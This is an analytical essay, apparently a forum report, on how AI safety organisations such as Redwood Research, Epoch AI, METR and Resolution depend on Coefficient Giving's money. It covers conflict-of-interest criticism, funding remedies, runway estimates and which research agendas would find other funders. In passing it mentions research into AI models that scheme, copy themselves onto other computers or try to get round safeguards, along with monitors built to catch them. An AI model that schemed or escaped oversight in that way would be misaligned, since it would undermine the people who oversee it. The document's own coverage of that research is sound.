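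Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. The couple's stake in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage to its president make the accusation somewhat plausible. But Coefficient Giving could have refused because it thinks protests do little good, or because Good Ventures doesn't want to be associated with them.

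Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* restricts its staff more than its donors. Grant investigators must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests at least once a year. Its lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or remove an investigator from a case. Staff cannot trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary contains no rule on what the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, may own.

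In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a stricter policy for its own investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that Coefficient Giving will normally donate any shares it receives to the foundation immediately, so that neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. Manifund reports that these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

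The policy removes most of the incentive to favor those companies. Some remains because Coefficient Giving, which has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, could reduce its own grants if the donated shares became very valuable. This is a minor worry while the charity says it could use another $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. A bigger limitation is that Coefficient Giving's description of the policy does not mention the couple's older stake in Anthropic, which is probably worth more than all the new investments combined.

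### Political attacks

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic, and for the Tarbell Center, which he accused of spreading fear about AI. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos, which did not check his claims, reported that his post had nearly 5 million views. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger said that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

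One step in Bass's chain is poorly supported, since METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its supporters. It does list the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz began to finance in 2026, so some of his money could still reach METR indirectly.

The Stanford Review instead accused effective altruists of orchestrating a campaign for a government-imposed AI slowdown. Much of its evidence consists of old forum accounts, past jobs and former relationships. These show that many people in AI safety know each other and probably think alike, but not that a donor told them what to conclude. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's claim that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests, because both can be true only if the slowdown Coefficient Giving's network allegedly wants would somehow suit Anthropic.

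Other critics have focused on journalism. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused AI-skeptical donors of paying to place reporters in major newsrooms through the Tarbell Center. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* named Time, Bloomberg and The Verge among the fellowships' hosts. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its journalism. Readers can't easily verify that claim, so a newsroom benefits from having many funders.

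Bak-Coleman's argument is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of its members share funders and former staff with effective altruist charities and AI companies. Billionaires who invest in the companies also fund the charities, which pay for the evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had a similar arrangement. Most would be suspicious, and they would have even more reason to be if Anthropic's employees paid the evaluators directly.

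Such attacks are especially damaging for groups that need to work with conservatives. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, describes Moskovitz and Tuna as notable supporters of Democratic candidates. Right-of-center groups therefore especially need the visibly right-of-center donors that Coefficient Giving's 2025 essay recommended for them. Many conservative groups would lose little from a withdrawal, because Good Ventures stopped funding right-of-center think tanks in 2024. The essay also recommended European donors for European groups, which could turn to Astralis or the German GTR fund. Manifund's list has no obvious equivalent for American conservatives.

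New money could also make the politics worse. Leicht warns that if political spending is too narrow and too visible, it unites opponents and invites suspicion. He notes that conspicuous industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has promised not to pay for lobbying, but its employees can spend their own money as they like.

### Caps, pools, levies and blind trusts

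The simplest remedy is to limit how much of an organization's budget comes from one source, as many of Good Ventures' grantees already prefer to do. Coefficient Giving has occasionally encouraged this by offering to match other donors' gifts. But limiting each donor's share does little if the donors have the same interest. An auditor that took 20% of its budget from each of five Anthropic employees would satisfy a 20% limit and still depend entirely on Anthropic's shareholders. It would do better to limit the combined total of all employees' gifts, as Barnes described.

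Even a combined limit would become harder to meet after a withdrawal. Suppose a nonprofit receives $4 million from Good Ventures, $3 million from AI company employees and $3 million from others. If Good Ventures leaves, the employees' share of its income rises from 30% to 50% even though they give no more than before, which breaks a rule that their share must stay below half. To restore its $10 million budget, the nonprofit would need slightly more than $2 million in new money from people outside the companies, and could take the rest from employees. Under a total ban on employee money, outsiders would have to provide the entire $10 million.

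Pooled funds put professional grantmakers between the donor and the recipient. METR already accepts money from Longview's pooled funds. An employee who contributes to such a fund without choosing the recipients has arguably not directed a donation to METR, so the wording of METR's rule might allow the money. This would not satisfy critics like Bass and Bak-Coleman, who trace money through these intermediaries. Astralis avoids the problem by keeping employees' money out of its pool, which makes its grants more credible but the pool smaller. Pooling also works badly for policy groups that need recognizable donors, which is one reason Open Philanthropy gave for usually advising donors on their own giving instead.

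A levy would make every large AI company pay, whether or not it liked the auditors' findings. A 0.5% levy on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year. An independent board could assign auditors, so that no company chose its own. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is an American precedent: it made listed companies pay for a board that oversees their auditors. A levy is probably the best long-term source of money for routine safety audits, because it would grow with the industry and wouldn't depend on generosity. But it would require legislation, and the companies would lobby over the rate and the board's members. The money would probably come too late to help an organization that had just lost its main grant. Journalists and campaigners would also have good reasons to refuse money that politicians could take away.

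Blind trusts are less promising. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and can sell them without telling the owner. An Anthropic founder who put shares into one would know what was in it at the start, and the trustee could not sell most of them during the lock-up. The founder would also still work at Anthropic and probably own other shares. The trust would not make much difference until it had sold the shares and irrevocably committed the money. An auditor with ten years of funding in the bank would have much less reason to worry about offending the donor, though people could still ask why the donor had picked that auditor.

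Another option is to hide the donor's identity from the recipient so that an auditor couldn't favor the donor, but this conflicts with disclosure. The Examination avoids anonymous gifts because readers need to know who is paying. An auditor that accepted $20 million from an unknown person would look worse than one that named an Anthropic employee as its donor.

Donors could exchange grants without any new law or trust. Suppose a donor with no ties to AI companies gives $5 million a year to a training program, and an Anthropic employee wants to support an auditor. If the employee funds the training program instead, the other donor can move the $5 million to the auditor. The auditor gets the same amount from a more acceptable source, and neither organization has to break its rules. Advisers such as Longview could arrange many of these exchanges, but they would have to find enough donors with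 no stake in AI who were willing to stop funding their favorite projects. Critics could also still say that Anthropic's money had made the auditor's funding possible.

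## Which organizations would survive a withdrawal

A withdrawal by Coefficient Giving would hurt its grantees at very different times. Some have received large enough grants since 2025 to keep all their staff until 2028 or 2029. A few well-known organizations get little or nothing from Coefficient Giving. None of them faces an actual cut, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving was encouraging its strongest grantees to consider how they could spend more.

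### Four measures

Four questions give a rough idea of an organization's chances:

1. What share of its income comes from Coefficient Giving? This should include money that arrives through other funders, such as Moskovitz's contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).
2. How long is its runway, the time it can operate on money it already holds or has a firm promise of?
3. Who else would be willing to pay for its work?
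4. Can it cut costs without losing the team?

The runway depends on how fast an organization spends as well as on how much it has:

runway in months = (money held + money firmly promised) ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income from others)

An organization that has $12 million, spends $1 million a month and gets $400,000 a month from other sources has a runway of 20 months. If it raises its spending to $1.4 million a month, the runway falls to 12 months.

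An organization can easily cancel a conference, or buy less computing power one month and more the next. Salaries are much harder to cut, because an AI company might hire a laid-off researcher within weeks, and the researcher might not come back when funding is restored.

American nonprofits' tax returns often appear a year or more late, so they don't yet show how fast these organizations grew in 2026. Grant announcements and donor lists are more useful, but few give a total budget. The outcomes in the table are therefore judgments. They assume Coefficient Giving pays every grant it has promised and renews none.

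An organization "continues" if other funders could probably cover most of its current work, and "shrinks" if they could pay for only a smaller version of the same team. It "needs a patron" if its present plans would require a single new donor giving at least $20 million a year.

| Organization | Share from Coefficient Giving | Runway | Other payers | What it could cut first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
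| Resolution | All, at the start | Length unpublished; $108 million is firm | None yet | Computing, regranting | Needs a patron |
| Redwood Research | Probably most | About September 2028 | Few at this size | Computing | Needs a patron |
| Epoch AI | 96% of listed donations | About September 2029 | Small donors, paying clients | Planned hiring | Needs a patron |
| FAR.AI | Probably most | Unpublished | Schmidt Sciences, SFF | Events, fellowships | Shrinks |
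| Tarbell Center | Most, as of 2025 | Unpublished | Donors outside AI companies | Fellowships | Shrinks |
| CSET | Unpublished | Unpublished | Other foundations | Grants to others | Shrinks |
| BlueDot Impact | At least 36% of money raised | 2028 for its largest known grant | Donors of up to $45 million | New campus, grants | Continues |
| METR | Not a listed supporter | Unpublished | More than a dozen funders | Planned growth | Continues |
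| Apollo Research | Unpublished | Unpublished | GTR fund, perhaps AI companies | Unclear | Probably continues |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Probably little | Unpublished | SFF, individual donors | Unclear | Continues |

### Resolution and Redwood Research

Resolution says that $108 million of its $160 million grant is a base and that the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Only the base counts toward its runway, and part of the base is a small budget for grants to other researchers and shared infrastructure for the field.

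The condition could do the most harm just when Resolution needed the money. If Coefficient Giving announced that it was leaving AI safety, good candidates might turn down jobs at an organization with no other funder. Resolution would then hire fewer people and might lose the conditional money too.

Resolution has not published how many years the grant covers. If it spent $50 million a year, which is only a guess, the base would last just over two years and the full amount a little over three. It plans to seek money from a mix of sources once it has shown that AI can do much of alignment research. If Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding before then, Resolution would have to approach new donors without its main evidence.

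Resolution could save money on computing, since it doesn't plan any large training runs. Cutting staff would be much more damaging. Resolution was founded on the idea that researchers in several related areas make faster progress when enough of them work closely together, so losing half the staff might reduce its output by much more than half.

Its merger with Timaeus also made more of the field's researchers dependent on a single grant. The Manifund regrantors who first funded Timaeus could cover little of the budget of an organization that spends tens of millions of dollars a year.

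Resolution's best hope would probably be the reputation of its leader, Geoffrey Irving. He wrote *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper on supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors, with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Amodei has promised to give away most of his Anthropic shares. Few nonprofit founders are as well known to the people who could replace their main funder. But the lock-up on Amodei's shares could last until November 2027, and neither man has said he would support Resolution.

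Redwood Research is in a similar position, but its funding has a clearer end date. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that its grantmakers had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, so Redwood's money should last until about September 2028. A replacement donor would have to provide roughly $35 million a year, which is more than Tallinn put into SFF's entire 2026 main round and more than twice the largest grant Manifund lists for Macroscopic.

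Redwood existed before this grant and could go back to being a small research group. It would have to give up most of the expansion the grant is paying for, and its best-known researchers could easily find other jobs. METR already lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff, although Coefficient Giving described him in September as Redwood's chief scientist. He may work for both. If he has moved, Redwood lost one of its most important people while it had plenty of money, and would find it harder to keep the others in a funding crisis.

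### Epoch AI, month by month

Epoch AI is the easiest of the large grantees to examine because it lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it receives. Coefficient Giving has given it $47.8 million since June 2022. The other listed donors gave $2.2 million, not counting a Schmidt Sciences grant of unpublished size, so Coefficient Giving gave 96% of the published amounts.

Epoch's latest listed funding is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, for general support. This is one-third of the $68 million Coefficient Giving announced for the next three years, so it is probably the first of three equal payments.

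Epoch's donor list does not include its budget, but the earlier grants allow an estimate. From April 2025 to September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $7.9 million a year. Other donors and clients may have added around $2 million, which suggests that Epoch was spending about $0.8 million a month by the end of that period. Coefficient Giving says that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

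- Spending rises steadily from $0.8 million a month in October 2026 to $2.4 million in October 2027, then stays there.
- Other donors and clients provide $0.2 million a month.
- Epoch starts with no savings. It does have some investments, so the true dates could be later.

Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year starting | From Coefficient Giving | Other income | Spending | Left at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
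| October 2026 | 22.7 | 2.4 | 18.4 | 6.7 |
| October 2027 | 22.7 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 3.0 |
| October 2028 | 22.7 | 2.4 | 28.8 | −0.7 |

Without a renewal, Epoch would run out of money in September 2029, but it would have to start layoffs earlier to treat its staff decently. If salaries are two-thirds of its spending and laid-off staff get two months' notice and two months' severance pay, the severance would cost about $3.2 million. Epoch would have $3.7 million left at the end of July 2029 but only $1.5 million a month later. So most of the staff would have to leave by the end of July, and Epoch would have to tell them by the end of May.

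If Coefficient Giving failed to make the second and third payments, and Epoch had kept growing until then, Epoch would run out of money much sooner, by the end of December 2027. It would have to give notice by the end of August that year.

Epoch could last much longer if it learned of a withdrawal early. If it learned in January 2027 that it would receive no payments after the first, and froze its monthly spending at that month's $1.2 million, it could continue until September 2028. With the same freeze and all three payments, it could last until the middle of 2032, ignoring inflation. Epoch could do this because general support lets it decide how fast to spend the money.

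Epoch's expansion also increases the amount other funders would have to replace. Before the expansion, Epoch needed roughly $7 million a year from Coefficient Giving, which Longview or Macroscopic could have covered. By 2029 it will need about $26 million, and far fewer funders could provide that.

Epoch could try to earn more from clients. It has worked for the investment companies Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital and for the Electric Power Research Institute, which studies energy. These clients will pay for forecasts of computing or electricity use because they help them make money. But the clients might want to keep some forecasts private, and Epoch prefers projects it can publish. Epoch could probably replace a few million dollars this way without changing much, but not $26 million.

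### Organizations that would shrink

FAR.AI appears to have a healthy mix of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organization obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

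FAR.AI's funding is probably less evenly spread than its list of funders suggests. SFF recommended less than $1 million for FAR.AI in 2025. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund each had only about $10 million for all their grantees, and Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences had selected 27 projects. These three funders probably supplied no more than about $5 million of FAR.AI's $30 million. Unless CSET's contribution was very large, most of the money must have come from Coefficient Giving.

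Several of the other supporters would also be less help than they seem. The AI Safety Fund is closing, and SFF now gets nearly half of its main round from Moskovitz. CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019, so it might run short of money at the same time as FAR.AI. Only Schmidt Sciences looks clearly independent of Moskovitz's fortune.

FAR.AI could survive by undoing much of its expansion. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, add a team for technical work on AI policy, train at least 20 fellows a year, and hold three workshops a year instead of two. The extra workshop and the fellowships would be the easiest to cancel. A team of about 15 researchers might cost $5 million a year, which is a realistic amount to raise from several donors, and FAR.AI also earns consulting fees.

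The Tarbell Center would have fewer potential replacement funders, because its rules exclude donations from people newly wealthy from Anthropic. It could probably continue as a smaller program, since it can take fewer fellows each year and some foundations specifically fund journalism. Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of its publication, Transformer, which might have to close or find a separate funder.

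CSET studies how AI and other technologies affect national security. Belonging to a university would protect its name and offices better than its staff, because research centers usually pay their analysts from grants. It could also save money by cutting its grants to others, although that would pass part of the loss on to organizations like FAR.AI.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, would be safer than CSET. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a professor of computer science whose job doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. The center's researchers could also compete for AI Forge awards, which are open to American universities. An award would not pay for everything the center does, but it could keep a few of its students working.

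### Organizations that would continue

BlueDot Impact received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. That grant alone is 36% of the total. Coefficient Giving's full share is probably higher, since it made BlueDot another grant in September when it handed over a program for people changing careers.

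BlueDot's courses should survive a withdrawal. It had about 20 staff in October 2026, who would cost $6 million a year at a guess of $300,000 each, including overheads. BlueDot may have received about $45 million from other donors. Even after subtracting the $9 million it has already passed on in small grants, that would cover its staff for several years.

BlueDot's plans for growth are more vulnerable than its courses. Manifund reports that BlueDot wants about 50 staff within a year and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. If BlueDot had already hired the staff and signed a long lease before a withdrawal, it would have much less money left to keep its courses running. It would therefore cope better with a withdrawal announced in early 2027 than with one announced a year later.

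METR has a much wider range of funders. Its first very large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by the nonprofit TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for work with the research organization RAND on tests for dangerous AI abilities. METR would get $17 million of that.

The $17 million was a lot of money for METR at the time. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, puts METR's 2025 budget at around $8.2 million. If this is right, the $17 million would have paid for about two years. METR has since wanted to grow. Its *November 2025 progress report* said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total.

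METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, two old foundations with no special connection to AI safety. METR also names individual donors from the trading company Jane Street. Money no longer seems to be its main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that chief executive Beth Barnes was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money METR had raised.

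A withdrawal might help METR recruit, because people leaving other nonprofits would need jobs. But those nonprofits would also ask METR's donors for money. If Redwood and Epoch sought tens of millions of dollars from Schmidt Sciences, Longview and SFF, METR might get less from all three. It could not make up the difference with gifts from employees of AI companies, the donors with the most new money, because it refuses them.

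Apollo Research is harder to judge because its income is not broken down by funder. It launched in May 2023 with eight people, and *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that three of Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023. The GTR AI Safety Fund has also supported it, and its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI could lead to paid work if the agreement doesn't already include a fee. Apollo has a good chance of continuing, but this is the least certain judgment in the table.

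The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has already shown that it can survive without Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million in 2020, but the institute has since relied mainly on other donors, some of whom made their money in cryptocurrency. It sought $6 million in a public fundraiser at the end of 2025, and SFF also supports it. The institute campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so Anthropic's employees are unlikely to fund it if its current donors stop giving.

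Most of Coefficient Giving's grantees are much smaller than these ten and may have only months of funding left. They would be in danger first but would also be the cheapest to save. ChinaTalk, which reports on Chinese technology, was running on $35,000 a year when Manifund's regrantors found it in 2023. According to *Regranting in 2026*, it now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and Emergent Ventures. If Coefficient Giving left, either of the other two funders could probably cover the gap with one ordinary grant. A small group that only Coefficient Giving knows about would need another funder to find it before its money ran out.

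### Bigger grants and a later cliff

The large grants of 2026 would give their recipients time to adjust, even if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety abruptly. If it made no new AI safety grants from January 2027 but honored its existing commitments, Redwood would have about 20 months of funding and Epoch more than two and a half years. By then most of the lock-ups on Anthropic's shares would have ended, and some of the new donors would have hired advisers.

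But the grants also make the organizations much more expensive to rescue. Redwood needs about $35 million a year, Epoch will need about $26 million, and Resolution might need $50 million. The total of $111 million a year would take between 20% and 31% of the $359 million to $554 million that the smaller philanthropies have of their own to give in 2026. Those funders also have their existing grantees to support.

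Coefficient Giving reports that it made most of its catastrophic risk grants over $20 million in 2026. Many of the recipients will probably also need renewals around the same time, in 2028 and 2029. If Coefficient Giving had withdrawn by then, they would be asking the same few donors for money at once. Until then they would look well funded, so a new donor could easily decide there was no hurry.

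Higher salaries make a withdrawal harder to survive. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can attract the best people. When its grant ends, an organization can stop buying computing power, but it can't easily halve everyone's salary. A successor would have to pay $20 million a year to keep a team of 40 people at $500,000 each, twice what the same team would cost at $250,000 each.

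Grantees could protect themselves by growing more slowly and saving part of each grant. Epoch's money would last almost three years longer if it capped its spending at $1.2 million a month instead of tripling its budget. Whether slower growth and saving are wise depends on how soon the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Coefficient Giving expanded fast partly because it thinks transformative AI could come within the next few years. An organization that shares this view might reasonably spend everything by 2029 and accept that it may not exist in 2032, while one that expects slower progress would have good reason to save more.

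## Which research agendas would find another funder

A line of research can outlive the organization that started it. If Redwood Research closed, researchers at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would keep working on safeguards against models that people can't trust. Conversely, an organization that lost Coefficient Giving's funding could survive by working on a new funder's questions, leaving nobody to pay for work on its old ones.

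The table sorts eleven kinds of work by who else has a reason to fund it. This assumes Coefficient Giving stops funding AI safety entirely, although it is currently expanding. Work that "continues" has several funders who want roughly the same research. Work that "changes" has funders who want a different version of it, and work that "needs a patron" depends on one or two private donors caring about it.

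| Kind of work | Who else would pay | What would probably change | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | AI companies, universities, governments | More practical, less basic science | Continues |
| Model evaluation | AI companies, AISI | More security tests, less public data | Continues |
| Robustness and security | AI companies, investors, governments | Less help for open models | Continues |
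| Safeguards against untrusted models | AI companies, AISI | Fewer outside critics | Continues |
| Theoretical alignment | AISI, ARIA, universities | Shorter, better-defined projects | Changes |
| Training for new researchers | AI companies, universities | Fewer people for policy and nonprofits | Changes |
| AI policy research | Foundations, governments | Questions that suit the client | Changes |
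| Agent foundations | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), small funds | Little, unless SFF shrinks | Needs a patron |
| Moral status of AI systems | Macroscopic, Longview's clients | Fewer long-term jobs | Needs a patron |
| Campaigns to slow or halt AI | Jaan Tallinn, the public | Little, unless Tallinn stops | Needs a patron |
| Work in countries with few local donors | Astralis, GTR fund | More focus on Europe and Asia | Needs a patron |

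### How many payers each subject has

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, is the broadest survey of who works on technical AI safety. Its database, Shallow Review, lists papers for each research agenda and often gives the agenda's funders and the number of people working on it full-time. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each, so their numbers are rough.

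The database has 202 entries for papers on what happens inside models and 183 for papers on evaluations, compared with 65 for theory. The reviewers list the funders of tests of what models can do as "basically everyone", but they name a funder for only two of the nine theory agendas. They may have missed some funders of theory, but if many were eager to fund it, the reviewers would probably have found more.

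AI companies publish some of this research themselves. The reviewers list 21 papers from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI, six from Meta, and none from xAI or Chinese companies.

### Interpretability, evaluation and security

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps companies find faults before their customers do and interests academics for its own sake. According to Shallow Review, 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering (breaking a model into parts and checking what each does). Another 50 to 100 work on separating the concepts that overlap in a model's internal activity.

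Several funders outside the companies also support interpretability research. Schmidt Sciences devoted one of its three AI safety calls in 2026 entirely to interpretability, and Manifund reports that it is running an interpretability competition with researchers at Northeastern University. AI Forge and AISI's Alignment Project also cover the subject.

With these funders, the research would probably become more practical. One branch uses simple tools on specific safety problems without trying to understand the whole model, and its funders include Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Another branch studies how structure develops inside a model during training, and its listed funders are Manifund, SFF and EA Funds. Timaeus, the main group working on it, has since joined Resolution, which depends on Coefficient Giving. So even within a popular subject, Coefficient Giving's withdrawal could leave some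 questions with very few funders.

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Governments have obvious reasons to pay for tests of dangerous abilities. The British government is the only funder listed for tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself onto other computers, and both AISI and the companies fund tests related to biological and chemical weapons. The companies' pooled AI Safety Fund supported similar work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grantees who received more than $5 million in total, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming without examining a model's internals.

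Companies and governments often use tests that somebody else paid for. Open Philanthropy funded Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, and also funded LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. Coefficient Giving reports that evaluators now use both to check advanced models before release. If philanthropists stopped paying for such tests, companies would probably write their own, since they need them, and each could choose how hard to make its test.

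Funding for public statistics on AI progress would be harder to replace than funding for tests. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI partly because there is often little commercial incentive to collect and publish reliable data. A company that knows how fast its competitors are improving would rather not share that knowledge.

Robustness and security research makes models harder to trick or steal. More than 100 people work on safeguards such as filters that detect and block harmful behavior, and most of the big AI companies fund this work. Investors will fund some of it too. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, started as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a startup.

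Commercial demand is much weaker for safeguards on open models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that sells access to a closed model gains little from making a competitor's free model harder to misuse. Shallow Review lists AISI and Coefficient Giving among the funders of this research, but none of the leading AI companies. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, AISI would probably have to fund much more of the work.

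The British government also wants the kind of safeguards that Redwood develops. One of the two goals in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to. AI companies need such safeguards for their own agents, especially after the Hugging Face break-in, and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work on them. The field would mainly lose outside researchers who can say publicly that a company's safeguards don't work.

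### Theory, training and policy research

For these three kinds of work, a new payer might keep the people but not the questions.

Theoretical alignment uses mathematics and computer science to work out when an AI system can be relied on to behave as intended. AISI is the most likely new funder for this work. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the project's priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory, cryptography and computational complexity. A theorist could keep working on many of the same questions under a government grant.

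Competition for those grants is severe. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, applications would rise, possibly without any increase in the budget.

AISI also judged proposals on whether they were feasible and whether anyone could act on the results. These criteria are sensible for public money, but they suit researchers who already know what they want to prove. Someone who needs three years to find the right question would have trouble writing a convincing plan. A university might still employ that person, because professors can choose their own topics, but it would expect results that other mathematicians or computer scientists found interesting.

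Researchers on one agenda try to prove that a safety method would succeed given enough data and computing power. The reviewers estimate that 5 to 10 people work on it and name AISI as its only funder. Geoffrey Irving was one of them before he left AISI to lead Resolution. If more of them follow him, this government-funded research will come to depend on Coefficient Giving.

AI companies could also hire theorists, but they would be more likely to give them other work than to continue their research agendas. A company can give a good mathematician dozens of problems that matter to its next model, so it would need unusual patience to pay that person to study systems that don't exist yet.

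Companies want to hire graduates of training programs and would pay for some of the training, as Anthropic already does. But a company would train newcomers in its own methods and on its own problems. MATS, one such program, also finds mentors in AI governance, and some of its alumni work for the American government. A company has much less reason to train people who may later regulate it.

Universities would replace some of the technical training through doctoral programs, which take years. Private alternatives are small or unreliable. Schmidt Sciences is offering up to three fellowships in 2027, at $160,000 each, with AI alignment and interpretability among its priorities. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the program. A withdrawal would probably shrink the training programs more than the research they lead to, at least for the first few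 years, because people who had already been trained could still do the research.

AI policy researchers study which laws, standards and international agreements would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy has paid established institutes such as RAND and the Center for New American Security to study the security of AI chips and models. These institutes have other clients and could keep many of their staff if Open Philanthropy cut its funding. But a defense ministry is much more likely to hire them to study how to stop a rival country from stealing a model than to study whether its own government should stop building one.

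Some private money would remain for research on awkward questions. The Future of Life Institute's largest grants in 2025 were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million toward an SFF prize for getting AI companies to inspect each other's security. Researchers would need salaries before they could win the prize. SFF says it will consider grants for people preparing such inspections, which would partly meet that need.

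Right-of-center policy research shows how uncertain a funder's boundaries can be. Good Ventures stopped funding right-of-center think tanks in 2024, but according to an October 2025 comment on *An update from Good Ventures*, it would consider a wider range of such work on AI, case by case. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* argued that a funder this important should be open about what it won't support. Someone who cares about an excluded subject might then earn money to fund it instead of working on it.

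### Agent foundations and corrigibility

Researchers in agent foundations try to define precisely what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. Supporters hope this will lead to a theory that would still be true of AI systems far more capable than people. The research has no customers and may not help anyone control today's models, so neither companies nor governments have a strong reason to fund it.

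Agent foundations research has already continued on a small scale without much help from Open Philanthropy, using money from SFF and individual donors. An evaluator in SFF's 2024 round listed most of this work among the things that Open Philanthropy considered below its funding bar. ILIAD now also funds basic alignment research inside and outside universities, but it doesn't publish the size of its grants.

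Corrigibility, a neighboring subject, is about designing AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Manifund describes a Corrigibility Research Fund that received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them, an average of $16,500 each. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. These sums can support someone for a few months but not for a career.

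Subjects with so few funders are vulnerable to one funder's decision. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, who studies how different minds come to form the same concepts, because it objected to his public statements. SFF may have had good reasons, but a theorist in Wentworth's field who loses a grant has very few other places to apply, while an interpretability researcher would have a dozen.

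However, the patron would not need to be very rich. Shallow Review gives staff numbers for eight of its nine theory agendas, and they add up to between 14 and 73 full-time people. At a guess of $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost:

14 × $300,000 ≈ $4 million a year  
73 × $300,000 ≈ $22 million a year

The total leaves out agent foundations itself, so the true figure is somewhat higher, although some people may appear under more than one heading. One interested Anthropic founder could pay for all of this work. Even $22 million is about 2% of what Coefficient Giving is committing to AI safety in 2026, and Tallinn alone put more than that into SFF's main round.

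### The moral status of AI systems

Some researchers study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore this subject in 2024, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. In the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone from the research organization Rethink Priorities said they thought the organization had lost significant funding for digital sentience work because of the change. Rethink Priorities had raised some money elsewhere but had no long-term commitments.

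If Open Philanthropy withdrew its funding, many small research areas would probably continue, but without anyone who could promise a researcher a job for five years.

Good Ventures reopened AI welfare to recommendations in October 2025. That helps researchers, but it also leaves the field more exposed than it was a year earlier if Good Ventures withdraws again. Macroscopic is the clearest alternative, since AI welfare is one of its main interests. Longview has a private fund for digital minds, but by November 2026 the fund's page on Longview's website no longer worked, so outsiders can't easily tell how active it is.

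AI companies could pay for model welfare research, and Anthropic has done some on its own models. But a company would have a conflict of interest, because if researchers concluded that its models could suffer, it might have to change how it trained them or stop selling them for some uses. It could keep the researchers but steer them toward cheap improvements, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation. Someone outside the company would still have to ask whether it should be creating such models at all.

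### Campaigns to slow or halt development

Groups that campaign to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI would lose less than almost anyone else if Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding, because it already refuses to fund some of them, such as PauseAI US.

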